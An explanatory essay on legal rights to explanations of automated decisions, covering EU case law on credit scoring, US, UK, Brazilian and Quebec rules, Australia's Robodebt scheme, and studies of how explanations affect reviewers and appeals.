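A court reviewing an official's decision can start from the official's written reasons, but a decision made by software may come with none. Lawmakers then have to settle whether the person affected can demand an explanation, who must provide it and what it must contain. The European Union has the most detailed answers, mainly because of two court cases about credit scores.

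### A right in the preamble

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that affect someone legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law allows it and provides safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can give her view, contest the decision and insist that a human step in. Article 15 also lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

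Neither article mentions an explanation. The word appears only in recital 71, which belongs to the preamble and isn't binding by itself. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded that the GDPR gives nobody a right to have a particular decision explained. They pointed out that organisations owe people the same "meaningful information" when first collecting their data, before there is any decision to explain, so the phrase could only mean a general description of the system. The legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, and that nobody can properly contest a refusal without knowing what led to it.

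Courts didn't agree either. Górski reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required companies to disclose only the general weights of the factors they used. An adviser to the EU's highest court thought people should also get the reasons for their own result. The difference matters little for the invented lender's formula, because an applicant can work out those reasons from the weights and her own figures. But in a complex model, income might carry half the weight across all applicants while credit history decides one person's case.

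### Who has to explain a credit score

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), dealt first with who owes the explanation, in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after the credit bureau SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

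If that was right, nobody owed OQ an explanation. SCHUFA could say it hadn't made a decision, and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU closed this gap by holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that too low a score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

The ruling affects whether a score is lawful as well as who must explain it. If the score is a decision, Article 22 prohibits it unless an exception applies. The German court seriously doubted that the national law on scoring qualified as an exception, and the CJEU left that question to the German court.

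Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders use scores. Another bureau could therefore argue that its customers use scores differently. A bank that refuses 99 of 100 people with a low score clearly draws strongly on the score, but the judgment gives no way to tell whether a bank that refuses 60 does too.

### "The procedure and principles actually applied"

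In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU settled most of what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had found she couldn't afford it. When she asked for an explanation, the bureau sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. It said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

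The Austrian data protection authority ordered the bureau to explain properly. In 2019 a court confirmed that the bureau had broken the GDPR. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce that judgment, but the city refused, although the bureau had told her nothing more. She went back to court, which appointed an expert to work out what the bureau had to tell her. The expert listed her data, the mathematical formula, the value the bureau had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different figures received the same value. To let her check the information, the expert also wanted the bureau to disclose scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers.

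The CJEU held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated process worked and of its result. The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of their data was used. The organisation can't refuse to explain because the process is too complex.

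The court reasoned mainly from the purpose of the right. People need this information to give their view and contest the decision, and they can't do either effectively without understanding the reasons for it. Selbst and Powles had made a similar argument.

Sending someone the algorithm is not enough, because the court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. The ruling therefore covers explanations that people without technical knowledge cannot understand, as well as information that companies withhold. Publishing source code would not meet the bureau's duty to CK, and most likely would not meet any other company's duty to explain its decisions.

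The words "actually applied" mean that the law requires an explanation to be faithful to how the decision was made. The CJEU said that if the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one the bureau showed CK, the bureau must explain the difference. This makes it risky for a lender to explain a complex model with LIME, because LIME describes a simpler model that approximates the real one. A counterfactual is safer, since the lender can find one by running the real model on a changed version of the applicant's file.

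The court suggested that the Austrian judges could accept counterfactuals, meaning information about how far different data would have changed the result. It didn't require them, and a single counterfactual won't always be enough. If the invented lender told the applicant only that it would have approved her with an income of 45,000 euros, she wouldn't know that missed payments were among the data it had used.

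The Austrian judges also asked whether CK must be able to check that the explanation is true, because they worried that companies could otherwise send people false information. The CJEU gave her only part of what she would need to check it. She can use a separate right to get a copy of her own data and look for mistakes. But if the data is right and the company's description of its method is wrong, she will probably need help from a data protection authority, which can demand all the information it needs from the company.

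If a company thinks that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it has to give the material to the authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had denied access as a rule whenever it would endanger a trade secret, but the CJEU held that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. A company can therefore no longer refuse an explanation just by calling its method secret, as SCHUFA had tried to do, though the applicant may still receive less than she asked for.

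### Two refusal notices

The invented lender could probably meet the CJEU's test with a letter like this:

> We have refused your loan application. A computer program made this decision, and no employee reviewed it. The program used only three facts about you, which were your yearly income (30,000 euros, from your application), your missed payments (two, from a credit bureau) and the share of your credit limit that you have used (60%, from the same bureau). It estimated your chance of repaying at about 52%, and we approve applicants at 70% or more. A higher income raises the estimate, while missed payments and high use of credit lower it. We decided how much each fact counts by looking at how our past borrowers repaid. With the other facts unchanged, we would have approved you if you had missed one payment instead of two, if you had used 35% of your limit, or if you had earned 45,000 euros.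 If any of these facts is wrong, or if there is something else we should know, please write to us, and an employee with the power to change the decision will look at your case.

The letter describes the procedure, the principles and the data in terms that someone with no mathematical training can follow. The applicant can dispute the second missed payment if it wasn't hers. She can also see that the program had no information about her stay in hospital. The last paragraph helps her use her rights under Article 22 to contest the decision and have a human step in.

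The following letter would probably fail:

> We have refused your application after an automated assessment by logistic regression. Your result was s = 2 + 0.05 × 30 − 0.8 × 2 − 0.03 × 60 = 0.1, and 1/(1 + e^−0.1) = 0.525. The threshold is 0.70.

Everything in the lender's explanation is true, and a statistician could reproduce the decision from it. But the applicant can't tell from it what 30, 2 and 60 stand for or why they led to a refusal. The lender might reply that the CJEU was worried about complex formulas and that this one is simple, but that argument would be stronger if the lender had labelled the numbers.

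A readable letter can also fail. "Your credit history did not meet our criteria" is concise and intelligible, but it leaves out which data the lender used and how.

The first letter may reveal more than the lender would like. A competitor who knew that the lender used logistic regression could convert the 52% and the 70% into scores, divide the difference by the 15,000 euros of missing income, and get the true weight for income, about 0.05 per thousand euros. The lender could avoid this by leaving out both percentages. The letter should still pass, because the applicant would still know which facts counted, in which direction, and what would have changed the result.

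### When a good explanation doesn't help

Organisations can also break Article 22 simply by automating a decision. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the systems permanently closed their accounts. The authority found that these were fully automated decisions of the kind the GDPR prohibits, and that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about them.

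These are separate violations, so better letters would have fixed only the second. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed the decisions first.

According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the fine would be the second-largest so far under the GDPR. But enforcement was slow. The French regulator, CNIL, received the drivers' complaint in 2020, according to its *Automated decisions* (2026), and the case covered events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

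### When the duty begins

A lender can try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee make the final decision. This shouldn't work if the employee approves whatever the software recommends, given how the CJEU treated banks that rely on scores. But if she studies each file and often disagrees with the software, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the special right to an explanation doesn't apply.

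The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive sets a lower threshold, since Article 18(8) applies whenever a lender's assessment of a consumer "involves" automated processing of personal data. Górski considers this wording much clearer than the GDPR's. The consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, which must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing as well as its significance and effects on the decision. She can also express her view and ask for a review. The rules apply from 20 November 2026 through national legislation.

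Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds another right. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, such as one that sorts job applicants. A person who believes the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

| Rule | When it applies | What the person can ask for |
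|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The decision is solely automated, or a lender draws strongly on an automated score | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment involves automated processing | The logic, risks, significance and effects of the processing |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A deployer bases a significant decision on a high-risk system's output | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

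It is hard to say when Article 86 starts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the AI Act's timetable. Under the new version, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026, with a list of exceptions. Article 86 isn't on that list, so it has formally applied since that date. But the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit start only on 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). These include the rule that classifies the systems as high-risk.

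People probably can't rely on Article 86 for hiring decisions before December 2027, when the Act's rule for classifying systems as high-risk starts to apply. A rejected job applicant could argue that Article 86 already covers hiring software because an annex to the Act lists it. The employer could answer that this software isn't legally high-risk until the classification rule applies, and the employer seems to have the better argument.

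For consumer loans, Górski thinks Article 86 will not matter even then, because it gives way to other EU laws that provide the same right. This is true where the Consumer Credit Directive applies. But Article 86 gives way only "to the extent" that another law provides the right, so it could still fill gaps, such as when a small business owner borrows for the business.

None of these rights helps an applicant whose file a loan officer judged entirely on paper. EU law therefore contains the kind of double standard that Zerilli and colleagues opposed. The double standard has little practical effect in consumer lending, since hardly any lender works without a computer. It matters more where people still decide by judgement alone, such as after a job interview.

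### Whether the applicant is owed a justification

Górski thinks many lenders will comply formally with these laws without helping applicants. Methods such as SHAP and LIME were built for developers who want to find faults in their models, and Górski cites research in which lawyers didn't know how to interpret the methods' output. If a lender passes that output on to a customer, Górski calls it a "regulatory fiction", because it complies formally but the customer can't act on it.

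Górski proposes reading "explanation" broadly enough to include a legal justification, borrowing a distinction from the philosophy of science between how people reach a conclusion and how they defend it. People expect a judge to argue from facts and law, not to report what went on in her head. She may rely on an expert witness, but she can't justify her ruling just by saying that the expert decided the matter. In Górski's view, a bank likewise shouldn't be able to justify a refusal just by citing a credit score. It should set out the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that leads from them to the refusal.

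Some of the legal wording supports this. In guidelines that Górski quotes, European regulators ask organisations to tell people why the categories of data they use are pertinent. The CJEU relied on the same guidelines in saying that people should learn the rationale behind a decision or the criteria for it. The Consumer Credit Directive requires an explanation of significance and effects as well as logic. Górski also mentions that Berlin's data protection authority has already demanded justifications for automated decisions.

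The CJEU's reasoning supports it less. "The procedure and principles actually applied" describes how the lender arrived at the decision. The court wanted CK to understand the reasons that led to her refusal, and those may be bad reasons. If the invented lender took a point off everyone in one district because of the old factory closure, it would meet the CJEU's test by saying so clearly, without having to show that the rule was fair.

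EU law does require lenders to be able to justify what they do, but mostly through other rules. In *SCHUFA*, the CJEU noted that organisations must be able to show that they process data lawfully. The Consumer Credit Directive allows lenders to assess people only on financial information that is relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate. An applicant from the penalised district could argue that an old factory closure is not relevant information about her finances. The lender would then have to defend the rule before a court or a regulator, though it might not have to do so in its first letter to her.

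Górski's strongest argument is that an applicant can't start this dispute without something to argue against. One sentence per factor would often give her that. The hypothetical lender could write, "We count missed payments because borrowers who had missed two failed to repay more often than others." That reason arguably falls under the "principles" the lender applied, and the applicant could reply that she missed her two payments during a hospital stay. Requiring a full legal argument in every refusal letter seems to go beyond the law's present wording, so that part of Górski's reading is better understood as a proposal for reform.

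Letting a justification replace the account of what happened would also be dangerous. Dun & Bradstreet's letter to CK gave a respectable-sounding method and a good score, neither of which seemed to match her refusal. Górski suggests that language models could write justifications, with a layer of logical rules to keep them accurate. Without such a check, the models could produce a convincing legal argument for any refusal, whatever had caused it. The lender should have to state what it did before defending it.

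### Specific reasons in the United States

The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but its rule for credit is older than the GDPR and broader in one respect, because it applies whether a person or a program made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant must give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires those reasons to be the principal ones. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed its internal standards or didn't reach the necessary score.

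The official commentary on Regulation B also requires faithfulness. The reasons a lender gives must relate to factors it actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason for its decision. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. "Income, missed payments" could therefore be enough in the United States, though it would almost certainly fail the CJEU's test.

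The commentary also describes two acceptable methods lenders can use to pick the reasons, but requires neither. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

The Shapley calculations for the invented lender showed that a different comparison can change the main reason from missed payments to income, and a letter giving either reason could be lawful.

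In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency in charge of these rules, told lenders that they may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that lenders can't tick the closest item on the government's sample form if that isn't the real reason. The agency withdrew both statements in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The duty remains because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, and neither makes an exception for models that are hard to explain. But lenders have lost official advice on how the duty applies to such models, and they may conclude that the agency is less interested in enforcing it.

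Outside credit, public employees may be able to rely on the Constitution. Houston's school district rated teachers with a private company's software, which estimated their effect on pupils' test results, and could dismiss those with low scores. The company kept its method secret, so teachers couldn't check whether it had calculated their scores correctly. Their union sued, and in 2017 a federal court in Texas held that this could violate the teachers' right to fair procedure and let the claim go to trial. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

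The judge asked for more than the CJEU gave CK. A teacher needed to be able to verify the score, and an intelligible summary wouldn't have allowed that. The judge also treated trade secrets differently. The company could keep its method secret, but the district might then have to stop using it to dismiss people. This puts the burden of secrecy on the organisation that chose the software. However, the constitutional right protects people only against the state, so a private school could have used the same scores.

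Colorado has tried to go further. A law it passed in 2024 would have required companies using high-risk AI to tell people the principal reasons for an unfavourable decision and how the AI had contributed. It would also have let people correct their data and appeal, to a human where feasible. The legislature postponed that law before it took effect, then passed another, SB 26-189, in 2026. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. How demanding it is will depend partly on the accompanying rulemaking.

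### Britain, Brazil and Quebec

Britain kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU but loosened them in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions to automate an important decision, unless they use especially sensitive data, such as health records. They must tell people about such decisions, let them respond and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved.

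Under these rules, a company that automatically suspended drivers in Britain might act lawfully if it told them about the decision and let a person review it afterwards. Because British applicants have less protection against the automation itself than people in the EU, they depend more on the quality of the explanation. Yet British courts don't have to follow the CJEU's judgment in CK's case, though they may take it into account.

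Brazil's data protection law lets people ask for a review of a solely automated decision, but this right may offer little protection. In 2019 the president vetoed a requirement that a human carry out the review, so a lender could answer a complaint by running another program. If a company withholds information about its criteria because they are trade secrets, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. The applicant still doesn't get her explanation, but the company's refusal can lead to an investigation of how the system treats everyone.

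In Quebec, anyone subject to a solely automated decision can ask the company for the reasons, principal factors and parameters that led to it. The law lists reasons separately from factors, so it seems to require more than "missed payments and credit use", which may bring it closer to what Górski wants. But the reasons the company must give are those that led to the decision, whether or not they were good.

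## Whether explanations make institutions answerable

Most of these laws try to give an explanation to the person affected, a regulator or a court. Whether the organisation has to answer for its decision depends on what the recipient can do with the explanation. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test because its method was simple enough to explain in a sentence, yet the government used it for more than four years without a legal basis.

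### A simple rule with no legal basis

Robodebt is the welfare debt system that Vredenburgh used as an example. Its purpose was to find people who had received too much in benefits because they had under-reported their wages. As the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes, the software took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights under review, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. For a full year, the calculation was

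assumed fortnightly income = yearly income / 26

Suppose a woman earns 26,000 Australian dollars in six months of work, then spends six months unemployed and correctly reports earning nothing. The software spreads her earnings evenly over the year, at 1,000 dollars a fortnight. If her benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above 200 (these figures are invented), she seems to have been entitled to only 100. The government would then demand 400 dollars for each of the 13 fortnights she was unemployed, or 5,200 dollars. She owes nothing, because the law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight.

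A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Its overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), describes how the government shifted checking onto recipients. Officials had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand and treated a mismatch with tax records only as a reason to investigate. From September 2016, the Department of Human Services sent 20,000 notices a week. Anyone who didn't reply or couldn't prove their earnings was likely to get a debt based on the average. Some people needed payslips from five years earlier, though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. The department also deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online.

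Estimates of the damage vary. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) cites the commission's figure of 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. In 2021 the Federal Court put the unlawful claims at $1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid a total of about $751 million.

### The officials who understood it

Recipients couldn't tell how the department had calculated their debts, because the notices didn't explain it. Better notices would have helped many of them. When people appealed, some tribunal members set their debts aside because an average can't prove what anyone earned in a particular fortnight. But the institutions that could have stopped the whole scheme either knew how it worked or could find out.

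In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing in February 2015 told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month didn't mention averaging and said no legislation was needed. It also claimed, falsely, that the government would assess income in the same way as before.

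In 2017, after the press had reported many false debts, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme. The Ombudsman's office examined the software's rules and concluded that they correctly reflected the law. When it pressed for the earlier legal advice, senior officials falsely said that the proposal had since changed to meet the lawyers' concerns. The Ombudsman decided that the report would not question whether averaging was legal, and ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

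The tribunal's rulings did little for anyone except the people who had appealed. The rulings were unpublished, and the department corrected those people's debts but kept using averaging. In 2018 a law firm sent a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, and officials never had it finalised. When a recipient took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before the court could rule on averaging. The government stopped relying on averages alone only in November 2019, after its own Solicitor-General had advised that they couldn't prove a debt.

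Bovens's stages of informing, debating and judging help show where the failure occurred. Recipients were badly informed. The Ombudsman was able to examine the software's rules, but officials misrepresented the legal advice. A perfectly faithful explanation of the software would have shown that it divided income by the number of fortnights, but not whether the law allowed this. An explanation also can't make an ombudsman press a difficult question, or make a department apply one person's successful appeal to everyone in the same position.

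The later consequences depended on documents and witnesses. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of 112 million dollars, and the judge saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The royal commission then obtained more than 958,000 documents, heard 115 witnesses, and found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), the first settlement had not taken this evidence into account. In June 2026 a judge approved a further 548.5 million dollars, including 475 million for about 125,000 claimants. The scheme has cost the government more than 2.4 billion dollars.

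Individual officials faced much milder consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet submission, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four people the royal commission had referred to it. It didn't refer anyone to prosecutors, because key admissions made during its investigation can't be used in a criminal trial.

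### What explanations do to reviewers

The Ombudsman had the power to ask for more, but a bank employee who reviews a model's recommendations may have only the recommendation, an explanation and a few minutes. Experiments show that explanations can make such reviewers less likely to notice when the model is wrong, even though they are supposed to help.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked people to judge the tone of beer and book reviews and to answer questions from a law school entrance test. Participants did better with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were, but adding explanations didn't improve their performance further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

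A readable model may not help either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw how the model calculated its prediction and others saw only the result. People who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting what it would do. But seeing the workings made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This weakens the argument that lenders should use readable models, at least if they expect their own employees to catch errors. When a file is unusual, a warning that says so may help those employees more than a list of weights.

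Explanations help more when they make an answer easy to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, gave 731 people mazes to solve with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced blind reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made it much quicker to check the AI's answer than to solve the maze. A reviewer can rarely check a loan decision so easily, since nobody knows yet whether the applicant will repay, but she can check the facts behind it. She can do that with an explanation like "two missed payments, on 3 March and 3 April, reported by this bureau", but not with "payment history: high influence", which includes no specific fact to verify.

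Some explanations have no content. In the photocopier experiment that Zerilli and colleagues cited, 60% of people let a stranger go first when she asked to copy five pages and gave no reason. That rose to 93% when she added that she had to make copies, almost the same as the 94% who agreed when she said she was in a rush. When she wanted to copy 20 pages, 24% agreed with or without the empty reason, compared with 42% for the real one.

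*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested for the same effect in software. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food, with a real explanation, an empty one or none. They reported similar trust after real and empty explanations, but with so few participants, the study can't rule out a sizeable difference. The photocopier results also suggest that people examine reasons more carefully when more is at stake. A refused borrower may well notice that "you did not meet our criteria" explains nothing, but she is less likely to notice that a specific reason is false.

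### Fewer appeals

ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, describes an experiment at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin on how explanations affect people who lose in court. The researchers asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. They told one group how the AI worked, told another how it had reached its recommendation, and gave a third no explanation.

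All ratings were on seven-point scales. Explanations raised people's confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22, and their emotional trust in it from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with an account of how the AI worked, and 4.33 with one of how it had reached its recommendation. Explanations seemed to build trust mainly by making people feel that the court had treated them fairly, and a sense of being respected accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

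Respect matters even to people who lose. But the participants were imagining a ruling, and real litigants have more at stake and often have a lawyer to advise them. The experiment also compared explanations rather than correct and incorrect rulings, so it can't show whether the people who gave up the idea of appealing were right to. A general explanation of how the AI works increased people's trust but gave them no information about whether their own case had gone wrong.

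The number of appeals is a poor measure. Suppose, for example, that a lender refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and that every appeal against a wrong refusal succeeds.

| Letter | Appeals by the 900 rightly refused | Appeals by the 100 wrongly refused | All appeals | Wrong refusals that stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 450 | 50 | 500 | 50 |
| Reassuring explanation | 315 | 35 | 350 | 65 |
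| Informative explanation | 270 | 80 | 350 | 20 |

The reassuring explanation and the informative one both reduce appeals by 30%. The informative one helps people see whether they have a case, but the reassuring one discourages everybody equally and leaves more mistakes uncorrected. A lender that counted only appeals couldn't tell the two apart, and the reassuring letter would probably cost it less. To compare them, someone would have to check a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed, and count how many were wrong.

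### The deployer explains, the provider holds the evidence

One department designed and ran most of Robodebt. A private lender is more likely to buy its model from a provider and its data from a credit bureau, and to run everything on another company's servers. The problem of many hands then affects the explanation itself, because the lender has to write the letter while other companies hold much of the information it needs.

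Jankov and Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, argue that EU law is getting better at settling who has the legal duty, but the organisation with the duty often lacks the evidence. Companies commonly log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but they may not log the model's version, its instructions, the documents it retrieved, the thresholds, or any later processing of the result. Providers also update their models, so a system that a company tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

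This could happen even with the invented lender's formula. Suppose the lender bought it from a software firm, refused the applicant in March with a score of 0.1, and gets her complaint in October. By then the firm has changed the weight on missed payments from −0.8 to −0.4. When the lender reruns her file, she scores 0.9, which is enough for approval. The March formula would also have given 0.9 if she had missed one payment instead of two. Without a record of which version it used in March, the lender can't tell whether the score rose because her file was corrected or because the formula changed, so any explanation it sends her is a guess.

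British law leaves much of the responsibility with deployers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by members of both Houses of Parliament, finds that powerful developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations often have fewer resources and are not the best placed to spot risks or prevent harm. UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), which summarises the report, says that regulators lack the power to test systems before release or to block dangerous ones.

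The committee wants a new law that would give everyone in the supply chain a duty of care that depends on their role and the seriousness of the risk. High-risk systems would need approval in advance. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, organisations using AI with significant effects would also have to say so and fully explain what they use it for. That is useful, but the refused applicant would learn very little about her own case from "we use AI to assess loan applications".

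Rana (2026), in *Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences*, similarly proposes that a company's responsibility should grow with its control over the design and data, its ability to foresee or limit harm, and the extent to which it alone holds the evidence. Rana's first example is iTutorGroup, a tutoring company that paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a US discrimination case. The government alleged that its hiring software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and the case involved more than 200 qualified applicants. A rule like that is as easy to explain as Robodebt's, but rejected applicants couldn't see it.

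If responsibility shifts towards providers, the lender may refer the applicant to the software firm, and the firm may reply that the lender chose the cutoff. She would then be in the same position as OQ, when SCHUFA and the bank each had only part of the answer. It would be better for the deployer to owe the applicant the whole explanation, and for the provider to owe the deployer the evidence. The lender's contract could require notice of every change, access to old versions and permission for outsiders to test the model. A small lender may lack the bargaining power to get these terms from a large provider, which is a good reason to put them in the law.

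### What to require besides explanations

Smith (2025) points out in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems* that explaining why an algorithm denied someone benefits may reveal nothing about bias in the data or the influence of private suppliers. Other requirements can provide information that an explanation does not.

| Requirement | Question it answers |
|---|---|
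| Decision records | Which data, rules and people produced this decision? |
| Versioned models | What would the same system have done with a corrected file? |
| Audits | Does the organisation decide lawfully and consistently across many cases? |
| Independent testing | Does the system behave as its provider and deployer claim? |
| Human review with power to reverse | Should this decision stand? |

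The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments tell people in plain language when and how they automate decisions, give them a clear way to seek review, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. It also recommended a body to audit automated systems, standards for documenting important decisions, and a legal duty on departments to help the Ombudsman's investigations. That duty responds to what went wrong in 2017, when the Ombudsman depended on officials who were willing to mislead.

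An audit can miss errors if it doesn't test the assumptions behind them. When the Ombudsman concluded that Robodebt produced accurate debts "based on the available information", it accepted the assumption that caused the errors, since that information was often just a yearly total. An auditor who had compared a few hundred averaged debts with payslips would probably have found the problem quickly. Zerilli and colleagues distinguish between checking performance and checking credentials, which applies here because a certificate that the software followed its rules would have been true despite the errors.

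Human review is easy to provide in name only. The Joint Committee holds that having a person in the process isn't enough to make their involvement meaningful. A reviewer needs the file, enough time, and authority to overturn the result without asking the manager whose targets depend on it. The lender could publish how often its reviewers reverse a refusal, although a low figure might mean either that the model is good or that nobody is checking properly. It could find out which by slipping in some files with known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

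A serious objection is that most of these measures protect applicants as a group but not the individual who was refused. Suppose a credit bureau has mixed up customers with the same name in 10 of the lender's 10,000 files, including the refused applicant's. An auditor who examines 200 files at random has a 2% chance of picking hers, and about an 82% chance of picking none of the 10. The auditor could reasonably report that the lender's data are excellent, and the report would be accurate but would not help her.

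Robodebt shows that protecting individuals isn't enough either. Tribunal members correctly cancelled the debts of people who appealed, but hundreds of thousands of others kept receiving the same kind of demand. Carney thinks Australia's reforms since then have restored adequate ways to correct individual decisions but have neglected harm that affects everyone in a system. A person with a false debt may not have the confidence, health or money to appeal, and a remedy that requires an appeal doesn't help them.

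The two kinds of protection work best when one leads to the other. The royal commission recommended publishing tribunal decisions of wider legal importance so that people with later cases, and their advisers, could use them. Lenders could face a similar duty. If the applicant proves that her file contains another customer's missed payment, the lender should correct it, ask the bureau how the mix-up happened, and search for other files with the same fault. Lenders would probably do this only if a law required it, because the search would find mistakes that nobody had complained about.
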